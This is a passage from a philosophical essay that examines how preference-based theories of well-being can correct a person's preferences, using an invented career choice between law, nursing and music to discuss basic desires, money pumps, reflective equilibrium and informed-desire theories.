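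Their account does allow Mara's kind of mistake, though, and with weaker assumptions than the table needs. Mara believes law has two properties, free evenings and her father's approval, but it has only the second. To correct her ranking, we need to know how she weighs her father's approval alone against useful work. We can't infer this from her ranking of the careers as she imagines them, because it compares useful work only with approval and free evenings together.

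Mara could make the comparison she needs by not thinking about evenings. If free evenings were not salient to her, she would compare law and nursing on approval and useful work alone. (This fails if the lack of free evenings is a property she minds in its own right, since ignoring evenings would hide that property too.) So the theorist can correct Mara's ranking without any numbers, provided that her weighing relation covers the right pair of combinations.

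### When the value of a whole is not the sum of its parts

Dietrich and List let the weighing relation rank combinations in any way. The table is stricter, because it adds up separate values. *Is Evaluation Holistic?* (2008), a blog post, gives an example where adding up goes wrong. Somebody who rates states of the world by summing pleasure and pain will count a sadist's pleasure as an improvement, but one may well think it makes the world worse, because a pleasure's contribution depends on what it is pleasure in.

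The post discusses whether we build preferences between whole worlds from particular desires, or start with preferences between whole worlds and abstract the particular desires from them. It cites Liz Harman's analysis as an example of the second approach, on which a person desires something, all things considered, if and only if she prefers the nearest possible world where it is the case to the nearest where it isn't. Mara's desire for free evenings would then be derived from her preference between two whole lives. The post raises the concern that such desires may no longer have strengths, in which case there would be no figure of 4 to put in the table. The reply to the circularity objection would also have the order backwards, since overall preferences would be the inputs.

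This could change the verdict on law. Mara values free evenings and her father's approval together at 6. That fits with approval being worth 2 by itself, but also with other figures. Perhaps his approval would matter much more to her if the job left her no life outside work, and would be worth 5.5 by itself. Law would then beat nursing even without the evenings. Her valuation of the law career she imagined is therefore not enough to work out how she values the one she would get.

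A different version of the reply still works. Mara can compare two whole lives under accurate descriptions, one with her father's approval and no free evenings, the other with useful work. Suppose she prefers the second. She can hold this preference without yet preferring nursing to law, because she has matched law with the wrong description. In standard rational choice theory, as Dietrich and List present it, a person's preferences between fully specified outcomes never change, but her preferences between actions may change as she learns where they lead. The inputs to the correction are then overall preferences, but not the ones being corrected. The correction would be circular only if its inputs included Mara's preference for law under the bare name "law", whatever law turned out to be like.

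Holism requires more information, because each combination of features might need its own value. Four features valued separately need only four values, but they form sixteen combinations, counting the empty one. In the chapter *Separability*, a utility function for flats assigns values to whole lists, such as 40 square metres, central and £500 a month, because a flat's desirability depends on how its attributes combine. This is manageable with three attributes, but a career has thousands. Fehige and Wessels ask how real people could react to an entire possible world, when "our mind's eye has a limited field of vision". Mara may have no preference between many of the lives that a fully holistic correction would have to compare, in which case there would be no basis for correcting her ranking.

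In practice she will have to treat some features as independent. This assumption is plausible for her father's approval and the length of her commute, but much less plausible for useful work and free evenings. A theorist who assumes that all features are independent will sometimes revise rankings that were already right.

### Whether a basic preference can be irrational

So far, the theory can correct Mara's ranking if it can rely on her basic preferences. Critics will say these preferences may be just as bad. Fehige and Wessels mention preferences for eating mud and for exterminating a racial minority. Somebody might hold either one consistently while fully understanding what it involves.

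Hubin holds that a basic desire cannot be irrational in a way that deprives it of its force as a reason. He calls a desire "rationally impotent" if satisfying it would not make an action any more rational. His answer does not cover desires that are logically impossible to satisfy, which he sets aside.

For Hubin, a desire can be basic however it came about. Someone who associates turning on taps with the pleasure of a cool drink may end up wanting to turn on taps for its own sake, and that desire is now basic. He agrees that one can criticise basic desires for their effects. A desire to watch the late show every night may keep a person from things she cares about more, and then she has a reason to get rid of it. Mara may likewise have a reason to get rid of her wish for her father's approval if it leads her to choose law, worth 2, over a career worth 5. But as long as she has the wish, pleasing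 him still counts for something, and law is still worth 2.

This view comes from David Hume, who held that a desire is irrational only if it depends on an irrational belief, such as wanting a garlic necklace for fear of vampires. Hubin rejects Hume's argument, which seems to assume that only beliefs can be contrary to reason. A gambler may know that successive bets are independent and care only about winning, yet bet as though earlier results affected later ones. His action is irrational even though his beliefs are not. Still, the fault lies in how he tries to win, not in his wanting to win.

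Hubin then examines attempts to show that an aim itself can be at fault, such as Richard Brandt's, which tests desires by vivid exposure to the facts. Richard Norman argued that a desire for a saucer of mud, with no further purpose, is unintelligible and gives no reason to act. Hubin imagines a woman called Scarlet who has such a desire. She puzzles us partly because we don't know what would satisfy her, which might be owning the mud or holding it. Once that is clear, we may still not understand her in the way we would if she told us that the mud came from her family's land. But Hubin doesn't see why she should need our sympathy to have a reason. If Norman's complaint is that nothing further justifies her desire, the same complaint applies to the desire to avoid pain, which is also basic.

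Derek Parfit's example is harder to dismiss. A man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a minor pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational because it is arbitrary, and the fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

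Hubin answers that things are arbitrary only from some point of view. Whether a pain is mine or yours is arbitrary from the point of view of morality, but not from that of prudence. So Parfit would need a point of view that reason requires everyone to adopt and from which Tuesdays don't matter. The man can't justify his indifference, but Hubin thinks the rest of us can't justify our basic concerns either. If the man offered a justification, such as a belief that Tuesdays are special, his indifference would be derived and not basic.

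A realist about value can reply that we do have a justification, because agony is awful on any day of the week. A preference-based theorist can't use this reply against the man if it means that agony is bad apart from anyone's aversion to it. The theorist has a better criticism, which Hubin doesn't pursue: the man will have a strong preference against the agony while it is happening. To use that preference to criticize his present choice, the theorist needs a principle about how much a person's later preferences count now, a question Fehige and Wessels list among the open problems for their view. With such a principle, the theorist could show that the choice is bad for the man without any external standard for his desires.

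Hubin claims only that the arguments he considers fail, not that every possible argument must. Verdejo takes a different approach in *Norms for pure desire*, proposing principles of coherence for desires that parallel those for beliefs. These principles would allow criticism of desires as such, but only of how they fit together, not of any single desire.

Hubin's view supports the reply about Mara by giving the theorist a principled reason to stop at her basic preferences. On his view, all of them supply reasons, and nothing she is rationally bound to accept counts against any of them individually. But the same reasoning applies to someone who consistently wants to exterminate a minority. Fehige and Wessels expect a preferentialist to say that we should stop calling people irrational for wanting to eat mud if they really do want to, which is easier to accept than the same claim about extermination.

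### Wanting a thing and being satisfied by it

The reply also assumes that Mara has her basic values before she works out her ranking. *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory* (Kusser and Spohn 1992) argues that this assumption often fails when people value their own feelings, because how much a person enjoys something often depends on how much she wanted it. A touchdown delights one viewer and worries another because they want different teams to win. A woman is miserable when she becomes pregnant, but two years later she is delighted to be pregnant again because now she wants a baby.

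Kusser and Spohn give the example of choosing a profession. If Mara wants a satisfying career, she can't just look up how satisfying each one would be, since that depends partly on how much she wants to belong to the profession. She would have to know how much she wants to be a musician to work out how much to want it. Kusser and Spohn trace the point to Joseph Butler, who objected in the eighteenth century that a person who loved only her own happiness would have nothing to be happy about.

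The problem affects only some items in the table. It arises when Mara values, for its own sake, an inner state that her wanting helps to produce. It doesn't arise for a free evening or her father's approval, because wanting them more doesn't change them. The problem should worry Lumer, who argues that at least the core of what people intrinsically value is pleasant feeling and the absence of unpleasant feeling.

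For such cases Kusser and Spohn replace the usual calculation with a condition of balance. The strength of a desire should match the satisfaction one could expect, given a desire of that strength. In a simplified version for Mara, suppose that what she wants from music is a feeling of fulfilment, which she values at 10, and that a career in music has no other value for her. If x is how much she wants the career, then

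x = 10 × (the probability of fulfilment, given that she becomes a musician and wants it to degree x).

Suppose the probability is 0.4 if she wants music to a degree below 6, because she won't commit fully to it, and 0.8 if she wants it to a degree of 6 or more. Then both 4 and 8 solve the equation. At 4 she should rank music below nursing, and at 8 above it. Both values are stable, meaning that she has no reason under this method to move away from either. A value of 5.5 is not stable, because if she wanted music that much, her expected satisfaction would be only 4.

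The theorist can therefore tell Mara that 5.5 is a mistake "strictly by that person's own measures", as Kusser and Spohn put it. This goes further than correcting her beliefs about lawyers, because it criticises a desire that she didn't derive from anything else. They add that a person's true desires are those in a maximal equilibrium given true beliefs, which would favour 8 over 4. But they doubt that anyone could deliberate this way. Mara has little idea how fulfilling music would be if she wanted it twice as much, and she can't simply decide to want it that much.

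In *The mutual determination of wants and benefits*, Broome (1994) agrees that wants and benefits often affect each other but argues that this is easy to handle within decision theory. Even if he is right, there may be two stable answers about music, and Mara's values alone may not tell her which to aim for. Kusser and Spohn also point out that someone whose desires don't satisfy her need not change them. She may learn to take satisfaction in what she already wants, for instance by directing her attention differently, and they don't think this irrational. In that case the theorist can't treat either her desires or her satisfactions as fixed and calculate the other from them, and each has to be adjusted to fit the other.

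## Correcting preferences by their consistency with one another

Adjusting wants and satisfactions to fit each other is one case of a more general method, in which a person tests each of her preferences against the rest. A theorist who relies on this method denies premise 2 of the circularity argument, that assessing a preference means comparing it with the desirability of the things it ranks. To assess Mara's preference for law over nursing, the theorist holds her other preferences fixed and asks whether this one fits with them. If it doesn't, it fails the test. Mara can later test any of the others while holding this one fixed, so none is permanently exempt.

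### Rebuilding a ship at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it, and they can never start again in dry dock. Neurath was writing about scientific knowledge, but the comparison suits preferences just as well. Mara can't set aside all her preferences at once to inspect them, but on this view she doesn't need to, because she can judge each one by the others.

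Ethicists usually call this kind of revision reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgements about particular cases and with general principles she finds plausible. Where they conflict, she gives up whichever she is less willing to keep, and continues until they agree. Mara's particular judgements include "law over nursing", and her principles might include transitivity.

In *Wer hat ein Problem mit irrationalen Präferenzen?*, Brun (2009) asks how much this method can settle. In one experiment he discusses, people choose between a cheap restaurant and a more expensive one with better food. The experimenters then add a third restaurant, which serves food as good as the cheap one's at a slightly higher price. Nobody picks the new restaurant, but more people now prefer the cheap one to the one with better food. To make her preferences consistent, someone who switches can revise her choice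 between the two, revise her choice among the three, or give up the principle that an option she doesn't want shouldn't affect her choice between the others.

Brun argues that reflective equilibrium rules out two extreme responses to such results: treating people's preferences as automatically rational, and concluding that all their judgements about which preferences are rational need revising. He thinks that choosing among the responses in between requires substantive claims about rationality, preferences and beliefs, which an appeal to the method can't replace.

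### The money pump

The best-known argument that Mara's preferences have to fit together concerns cycles. Suppose she now prefers law to nursing, nursing to music, and music to law. She holds a place at law school, and a dealer can swap places. He offers her a music place for her law place, and she accepts because she prefers music to law. He offers nursing for music, and she accepts that too. Then he offers the law place back for the nursing place and £20. She prefers law to nursing by enough to pay, so she ends up where she began, £20 poorer, and the dealer can start again.

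Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, thinks this version fails because a person who knows what offers are coming can avoid the loss. Mara can see that if she holds the nursing place, she will pay £20 to swap it for law. Swapping music for nursing would therefore leave her with law and £20 less. She prefers music to that, so once she has taken the music place, she refuses nursing and loses nothing.

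A different order of offers defeats her foresight. Mara again starts with law and knows the whole plan in advance:

1. The dealer offers to let her pay £20 and keep law for good.
2. If she refuses, he offers her nursing for law.
3. If she refuses that as well, he offers her music for law.

She works backwards from the last offer, music, which she would accept because she prefers it to law. Refusing nursing would therefore get her music, and she prefers nursing to music, so she would accept nursing. That means refusing to pay would get her nursing. She prefers law to nursing even with £20 less, so she pays, although she could have kept law for nothing by refusing every offer.

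This argument uses Mara's own preferences, including her preference for having the £20, and doesn't assume that any career is better for her than another. But it needs the principle that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. Gustafsson adds that a person's rationality shouldn't depend on luck, so it doesn't matter that Mara is unlikely to meet such a dealer.

The obvious escape is for Mara to resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and to stick to it. Gustafsson answers that when the offer of music came, she would have to act against what she preferred at that moment, all things considered. If she changed her preferences so that she no longer wanted to accept, she would have given up the cycle, and the argument would have succeeded. In an essay on why people who don't believe in objective values should bother to make their values systematic, Carlsmith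 rejects the claim that it is irrational to keep a commitment against one's later preferences. He also doubts that cycles do people much harm in practice, and suggests that someone who wanted more money or power might gain more from practising public speaking than from removing cycles from their preferences.

Carlsmith has another argument against cycles that doesn't need a dealer. In a version adapted to Mara, someone will draw a red, white or blue ball, each with a one-third chance, and Mara can have one of two tickets.

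| Ball | Ticket A | Ticket B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Law | Nursing |
| White | Nursing | Music |
| Blue | Music | Law |

Whichever ball comes up, Mara prefers what ticket A would give her, so it seems she should prefer ticket A. But both tickets give her the same chances of the same careers. This conflict seems a better reason to distrust a cycle than the loss of £20, because it doesn't depend on what she would do in a strange series of trades. But the argument still relies on principles about gambles, and someone attached enough to a cycle could reject one of them.

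### Three ways to break the cycle

Say Mara is convinced and wants to get rid of the cycle. She can do it by reversing any one of the three preferences.

| Preference she reverses | Ranking she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Music over law | Law, nursing, music |
| Law over nursing | Nursing, music, law |
| Nursing over music | Music, law, nursing |

If someone prefers nursing to music, music to law, and law to nursing, she can make her preferences consistent by reversing any one of them. Each reversal puts a different career first, and a rule to change as little as possible doesn't determine which one she should make, because each changes one preference and keeps two. Becoming indifferent between law and nursing wouldn't be enough, because if she still prefers nursing to music and music to law, transitivity requires her to prefer nursing to law. She could become indifferent between all three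 careers, but then she would lose all three preferences.

All three rankings are stable points of this method: once Mara has any of them, a check for consistency will give her no reason to leave it. So she knows that something has to change, but consistency gives her no reason to make one change and not another. (There are eight ways to prefer one career in each of the three pairs. Six of them are rankings and two are cycles, so consistency does rule something out.)

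Mara can resolve the cycle by giving up the weakest of her three preferences only if they have strengths to compare. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, distinguishes two ways to understand utility. For a realist, the strength of a preference is a psychological fact that a utility function may help to measure. For a formalist, a utility function only redescribes a person's ranking. Cyclic preferences have no utility function, so on the formalist view Mara's preferences have no strengths until she has repaired them, and she can't use strength to decide which one to drop. She can on the realist view, but dropping the weakest isn't obviously a good idea. Her preference for law over nursing might be the strongest of the three just because she is so sure about the free evenings.

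Carlsmith argues, against a common view, that removing a cycle means losing something. Mara really had all three preferences, so whichever she drops, she overrides something she cared about. He says there are "lots of different coherent agents you could become", and the prospect of saving a little money is no reason to become one rather than another. Flipping a coin would treat all three preferences equally, but it would be a strange way to choose a career.

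### Whether there was a cycle in the first place

Mara could also deny that her preferences are cyclic. She might explain that turning down music for law would be selling out, while turning down nursing for law would not. Law then counts as two outcomes, one with selling out and one without. She prefers law without selling out to nursing, nursing to music, and music to law with selling out, which ranks all four outcomes without a cycle.

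John Broome raised the general problem with a man called Maurice, and *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) uses his case to examine the main solutions. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Most people find these preferences reasonable, and the cycle disappears once "home" is split into "home without cowardice" and "home with cowardice".

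Unfortunately, the same trick works for anybody. In Filipović's example, Herb wants only a high return on his investments. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Herb has no cycle if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes. One can always add the alternative to the description in this way, so a ban on cycles would not rule out any pattern of choices between pairs.

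Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, raises this problem for what he calls moderate Humeans, who hold that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are. The method of consistency assumes roughly the same thing. Extreme Humeans hold that no combination is irrational either. Broome argues that moderate Humeans can't stay moderate unless something limits how finely they may describe outcomes.

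Broome himself counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Cowardice is a justifier if staying at home really would be cowardly, because that makes the outcome worse. The mere fact that Volkswagen was on offer is not a justifier. As Filipović explains, these judgments depend on claims about what makes outcomes good, and no rule of consistency implies those claims. This isn't a problem for Broome, since he doesn't define goodness by preferences. But a preference-based theorist who relied on the same judgments would be using a standard of value that the theory was supposed to replace.

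The ruling is also hard to apply. Filipović changes the case so that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To know whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse, we seem to need to know already whether it is reasonable for him to prefer not to feel this way.

Gustafsson needs a similar limit for the money pump. Otherwise Mara could say that she minds having law with £20 less only when she could have kept law for free. He replies that outcomes count as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. He also argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about an opportunity that has already gone. He admits that this restricts what people may prefer, and so departs from a purely formal theory. So money-pump arguments don't derive a standard from Mara's preferences alone, although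 they seem to at first.

James Dreier proposed a test that stays closer to the person's own attitudes. Mara can imagine choosing law over music in a case where that wouldn't be selling out, even though she could never face that choice. If she would then prefer law, her four-place ranking is consistent. If she would still prefer music, her talk of selling out didn't explain her preferences, and the cycle is real. Filipović objects that Herb could pass the same test if he had suitable preferences about imaginary choices, and that his preferences would still look just as circular.

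This objection is weaker than it looks, because a preference-based theorist can criticise Herb without any outside view about which differences matter. Herb supposedly wants only a high return, and Fiat shares pay the same whatever the alternative was, so his dislike of Fiat in one pairing conflicts with his own aim. If he also cares about pairings for their own sake, then he wants more than a high return, and consistency can't correct that unusual basic preference. The theorist can therefore catch people who misdescribe what they care about, but has to accept those who really do care about pairings. Filipović would call that too permissive. He proposes that we stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in some areas of choice but not in others.

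### Thoma's criticism of Bradley

Consistency would be easier to defend as a complete test if preferences were the only attitudes that mattered. Bradley, who treats preferences as judgements of desirability, comes close to holding that they are. He holds that a rational person keeps these judgements consistent and chooses in line with them, because rationality has to guide people using the attitudes they actually have. Thoma accepts that reason but argues that it supports a wider test.

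One of Thoma's arguments is that rational choice depends on how an agent describes her options. If Mara had a view about the weather and cared about getting wet, but left her umbrella at home without considering whether it would rain, her choice would be irrational even if all her preferences were consistent. Before she can compare options, she has to judge which of their features matter. Those judgements are about features rather than whole options, so they aren't preferences in Bradley's sense, but they still constrain what she can rationally do.

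Thoma's other argument is that an overall judgement sums up a person's reasons and doesn't add a new one. A buyer comparing two boats might find every relevant feature of one very desirable and every relevant feature of the other very undesirable, yet judge the second boat more desirable overall. Her judgement would be a mistake even if it were consistent with all her other preferences between options, and Thoma thinks that acting on it would be irrational. So Thoma proposes that a preference should track what the person's reasons support, whether or not she has judged correctly or judged at all.

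This gives Mara her first principled way to choose between repairs. Her attitudes to features take priority over her comparisons of careers, because the comparisons were only meant to sum up those attitudes. Given what she now believes about the careers, law should come first, and her mistake was to prefer music to law. If she learns the truth about lawyers' evenings, nursing should come first, and she should instead reverse her preference for law over nursing.

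The drawback is that Mara no longer treats all her preferences alike. She relies on something close to the basic preferences of the previous reply, and if two of those conflicted, she would again have to decide which to change. Thoma also doesn't say how people should combine attitudes to features into an overall ranking. And since Bradley and Thoma are discussing rationality, neither claims that a career is good for Mara because her reasons, as she sees them, support it. Bradley thinks that a deliberating person is usually trying to find out what is desirable, and that she can get it wrong.

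### Whether people correct themselves

Philosophers sometimes write as if anyone who saw an inconsistency in her preferences would want to remove it, and economists have tested this. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked laboratory subjects which axioms of choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with an incentive to answer carefully. The subjects then chose between lotteries, and their choices could conflict with the axioms they had picked. When that happened, the experimenters pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider.

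In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 60.0% of subjects selected all six standard axioms and only 3.6% selected none. The experiment also included control axioms, and 64.5% of subjects selected none of those, so most people weren't simply agreeing to every rule they read. Many subjects then revised their lottery choices to fit the axioms. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), they could also withdraw their endorsement of an axiom, which makes the experiment a fair imitation of reflective equilibrium.

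Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar procedure with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students faced the same decisions framed in different ways that expected utility theory requires people to treat alike. The researchers showed them where their answers disagreed and let them choose again. On average, the new choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms; the exception involved a counterfactual reference point. The method's "key assumption," Benjamin writes in a draft of the study, is that the updated, "reasoned" choices are the better guide to what people prefer.

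These experiments support part of the consistency reply. Many people treat some of their own choices as mistakes by a standard they have accepted, without anyone having to tell them what a good investment is. But a student who gave different answers to two versions of one question could make them agree by changing either, so greater consistency doesn't show that she kept the right one. Some subjects may also have revised their answers because an experimenter who pointed out an inconsistency seemed to expect it.

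People can also be consistent from the start about values they picked up by accident. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published experiments on what they named "coherent arbitrariness". They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, and asked them whether they would buy each one at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better of two wines above the other.

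The size of the effect is in doubt. When Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation with ordinary goods in 2012, they found only very weak anchoring. But checking preferences for consistency couldn't correct even a small effect of this kind. If a chance remark had made Mara value every career twice as highly relative to money, she would still rank the careers in the same order, and her trade-offs between careers and salaries could be consistent. She would, however, accept a much lower salary for the career she liked best than she otherwise would have.

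### Whether rival theories have the same problem

Defenders of preference-based ethics can reply that rival theories do no better. A realist who thinks that some careers are objectively better than others can't compare her opinions with the values themselves, so she has to test some of her judgements by others, just as Mara tests some preferences by others. If this makes correction circular, then all of ethics is circular, and it is unfair to single out preference-based theories.

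Carlsmith gives three claims that many people find plausible: it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. Any two of these claims imply that the third is false. Like Mara with her cycle, a realist who wants to be consistent must give up one of three things she believed, and she has only more judgements to help her decide which.

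But the realist can explain why she must choose. If there are facts about what is permissible, they can't conflict, so at least one of the three claims is false. Carlsmith observes that a person who doesn't believe in such facts can't give this explanation. She can't treat her intuitions as evidence about an independent subject matter, so it is unclear why she should make them consistent. She might simply want to be consistent, but that is one desire among many, and she may reasonably care more about what she would have to give up.

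Wedgwood makes a related point about transitivity. If "preferring" one option to another just meant expecting more money from it, preferences would automatically be transitive, because "greater than" is transitive for sums of money. The same would be true if preferences matched how good people expected each option to be. But Wedgwood argues that if preferences are what Humeans take them to be, even a fully rational person's preferences needn't satisfy the axioms of coherence. A preference-based theorist can respond with the money-pump and ticket arguments, but those arguments turned out to need assumptions about which differences between outcomes a person may care about.

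The two sides also disagree about whether someone whose preferences are fully consistent can still be mistaken. A theorist who grounds value in preferences, and corrects them only by consistency, has to say that she cannot. A realist can say that she is mistaken, for instance if her preferences are consistently cruel, even if no one can prove it to her. That possibility gives the realist a reason to keep inquiring and to trust some judgements less than others, such as those that people form in anger or out of self-interest.

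The comparison with other theories shows that testing preferences against other preferences isn't uniquely suspect, but it doesn't show that this procedure corrects as much as people want from a theory of the good. If Mara breaks her cycle by ranking law first, her ranking is as consistent as the other two and, given what she believes, agrees with her basic values. But lawyers work most evenings, and Mara could make all her preferences consistent without finding that out.

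## What a person would prefer if better informed

Mara can't learn what hours lawyers work by checking her preferences against one another. The third reply to the circularity objection therefore defines desirability by what a person would prefer if better informed. How good a career is for Mara depends on these idealised preferences, not on her current ranking. On this view, premise 1 of the circularity argument is false. The theorist can also correct basic preferences, which the appeal to basic preferences mostly had to take as given.

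*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two examples of preferences that need correcting. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. A man has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste if he tried it. A few true beliefs would correct the woman's mistake. The man's case is harder, because no description of pineapple seems to contain the information he lacks. Mara, who has never performed in public, may be in the same position about music.

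### Four definitions of better conditions

In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person confronts a desire by repeatedly bringing the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. According to Bruckner's *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (2016), Brandt counts only the desires that would survive this treatment.

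For Railton, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, made no cognitive errors, and never failed to take the means to his ends. Bruckner warns that Railton didn't equate a person's good in this sense with welfare, though many writers quote him as if he had.

Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, an essay first published in 1989, counts a thing as a value exactly when people in ideal conditions would tend to value it. His ideal condition is the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing that people can have. Someone with little idea of what it would be like to live as a free spirit, bound by no custom or loyalty, may value that life, but his valuing it is poor evidence that it is a value. He needs to imagine it thoroughly. (Lewis takes valuing something to be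 wanting to want it, so his theory also relies on higher-order preferences.)

Lewis wrote the essay for the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), where Michael Smith defended a similar theory of moral rightness. In his later book *The Moral Problem*, Smith says that what is desirable for a person to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly.

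### Why the informed self gives advice

Asking what a fully informed Mara would want for herself would be simpler, but it can misjudge what is good for the actual Mara. The informed Mara already knows what performing is like, so she has no reason to spend an evening at an open-mic night finding out. A theory that copied her wants would imply that the evening is worth nothing to the actual Mara, who doesn't know what performing is like and might gain a lot from going.

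Railton therefore makes the informed self an adviser. Mara's informed self wants things for Mara in her actual situation, ignorance included. Smith takes the same approach and explains why with an example from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost badly and feels like hitting his opponent in the face with the racket. If he were fully rational, he would feel no such urge and would walk over and shake hands. But he had better keep his distance, because he does feel the urge.

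Even critics of these theories like this feature. Roberto Fumagalli's *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* quotes Sobel's remark that it avoids an "implausible identification of interests between our informed and our ordinary self".

The adviser's wants may still depend awkwardly on Mara's ignorance. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that my informed self can't want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want. Suppose the adviser knows that Mara would love performing, but Mara's only evidence is a miserable school recital. The adviser can't reasonably want her to want a musical career unless some information could reach her and make it reasonable for her to want one. On Railton's wording, Mara's good would then depend partly on what the adviser could reliably tell her. It seems better to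 ask what the adviser would want Mara to get, and to leave for later how she might come to want it.

### Brandt's list of defects

Most philosophers agree that facts can show a plan to be mistaken, but many, like Hubin, deny that they can show a basic preference to be mistaken. Brandt's answer, in a chapter of Fehige and Wessels's collection, depends on how people acquire their basic preferences. He says psychologists agree that people come to want a type of event more when it has accompanied pleasant events. Thirst and hunger are exceptions, because body chemistry fixes them. When a person acquires a want through association, something may go wrong in the process.

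Brandt lists seven defects that reflection on the facts can expose. The examples here are invented.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Inadequate representation of the facts | Mara knows that nurses help people but has never pictured a patient recovering, so useful work hardly attracts her |
| Influence of a temporary state | She is exhausted after her exams and wants free evenings above everything else |
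| Generalising from an abnormal case | A teacher once humiliated her at a recital, and she has disliked all performing since |
| Overlooking unpleasant facts | She longs to be on stage and forgets the nights in cheap hotels |
| Failure to discriminate | She loved singing in a choir with her friends and now wants to sing solo, though it was the company she enjoyed |
| Suggestion by teachers | Her school taught her that the arts are for people who can't do anything else |
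| False or unjustified beliefs | She came to want her father's approval for its own sake because she thought he gave it only for real merit |

A preference with one of these origins isn't necessarily mistaken. Teachers suggest many sensible preferences, and Mara might keep hers after realising where it came from. Brandt proposes that a preference has been rationally criticised only if reflecting on such defects changes it.

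When the test works, it can do more than a consistency check. The philosopher Adrian Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but sixty is too far away for her to worry about now. If vivid exposure to the facts extinguished her desire to start smoking, her later self would be very glad.

"Rational by Shock", Anna Kusser's reply to Brandt in the same collection as his chapter, has a title that fairly describes what is worrying about the test. Suppose Mara pictures bedsores and soiled sheets every morning at breakfast until she can't stand the thought of nursing. Every image is accurate, and her desire for useful work has gone. But it would be odd to conclude that nursing had never been worth much to her, because the treatment might have worked just as well on someone whose desire had no defect.

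Piper raises a similar worry in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, about techniques that could remove almost any desire. Brandt answered that his definition was meant to "keep some touch with reality", since it condemns a desire only if repeated exposure would actually diminish it. Piper replies that "would" already makes the case hypothetical, so "actually" adds nothing. Brandt's argument is stronger, because what would happen to Mara, given her actual psychology, is narrower than what could conceivably happen. But it doesn't answer the breakfast case, in which Mara's desire really would fade.

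Piper also asks, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, whether a desire is rational because it survives the test or survives because the person recognises that it is rational. Brandt takes the first view, so any desire that survives counts as rational, even one that survives only because it is too deeply ingrained to change. The second view would require a standard for judging the content of desires, and preference-based ethics can't assume one.

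### Whether the conditions contain value terms

If words such as "relevant" or "rational" in these definitions just mean "leading to good preferences", the definitions are circular again. So each word needs a definition that someone could apply without already knowing what is good for Mara.

| Term | Neutral definition | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| "Relevant" information (Brandt, Smith) | Information that would change the desire if she thought about it | The breakfast images count as relevant |
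| "Vivid" (Brandt, Railton) | As detailed and lifelike as perceiving the thing | It doesn't say which aspects to make vivid |
| "Cognitive error" (Railton) | False belief or faulty inference | Very little |
| "Instrumental rationality" (Railton) | Taking what she believes to be the means to her ends | It doesn't say how to trade one end off against another |
| "Fullest acquaintance" (Lewis) | As much as a human being can imagine | There may be several fullest states |
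| "Correct" deliberation (Smith) | None that is generally accepted | It depends on what counts as a good reason |

Brandt comes closest to defining value without value terms, but as a result he has to accept whatever exposure to information does to people. Railton and Lewis can define most of their terms neutrally. Smith can't, but he doesn't claim to define value in wholly non-normative language.

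In his part of the symposium with Lewis and Johnston, Smith offers some help in identifying what interferes with rationality. Depression, illness or tiredness can leave a person unmoved by something she judges desirable. Smith calls her irrational in such a case, and points out that the same conditions also stop people from drawing ordinary inferences. This lets us recognise interference without first deciding what she ought to want, but it would miss apathy that left her ability to draw inferences intact.

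The idea of "full information" raises its own problem about values. Fumagalli reports Alexander Sarch's objection that these theories explain nothing if a fully informed person has to know the true theory of welfare. Mara's adviser would then know that music was better for Mara before forming any preference about it. A preference-based theorist can fairly limit the information to ordinary facts about hours, wards and audiences, since on her view there are no facts about what is good for Mara until the preferences are formed. The economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden, whom Fumagalli quotes, go further and call the idea of complete information "inescapably normative". Their claim seems too strong for information about working hours, but much more plausible for deciding how much of that information Mara should have in mind and how vividly.

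### Mara after a year of performing

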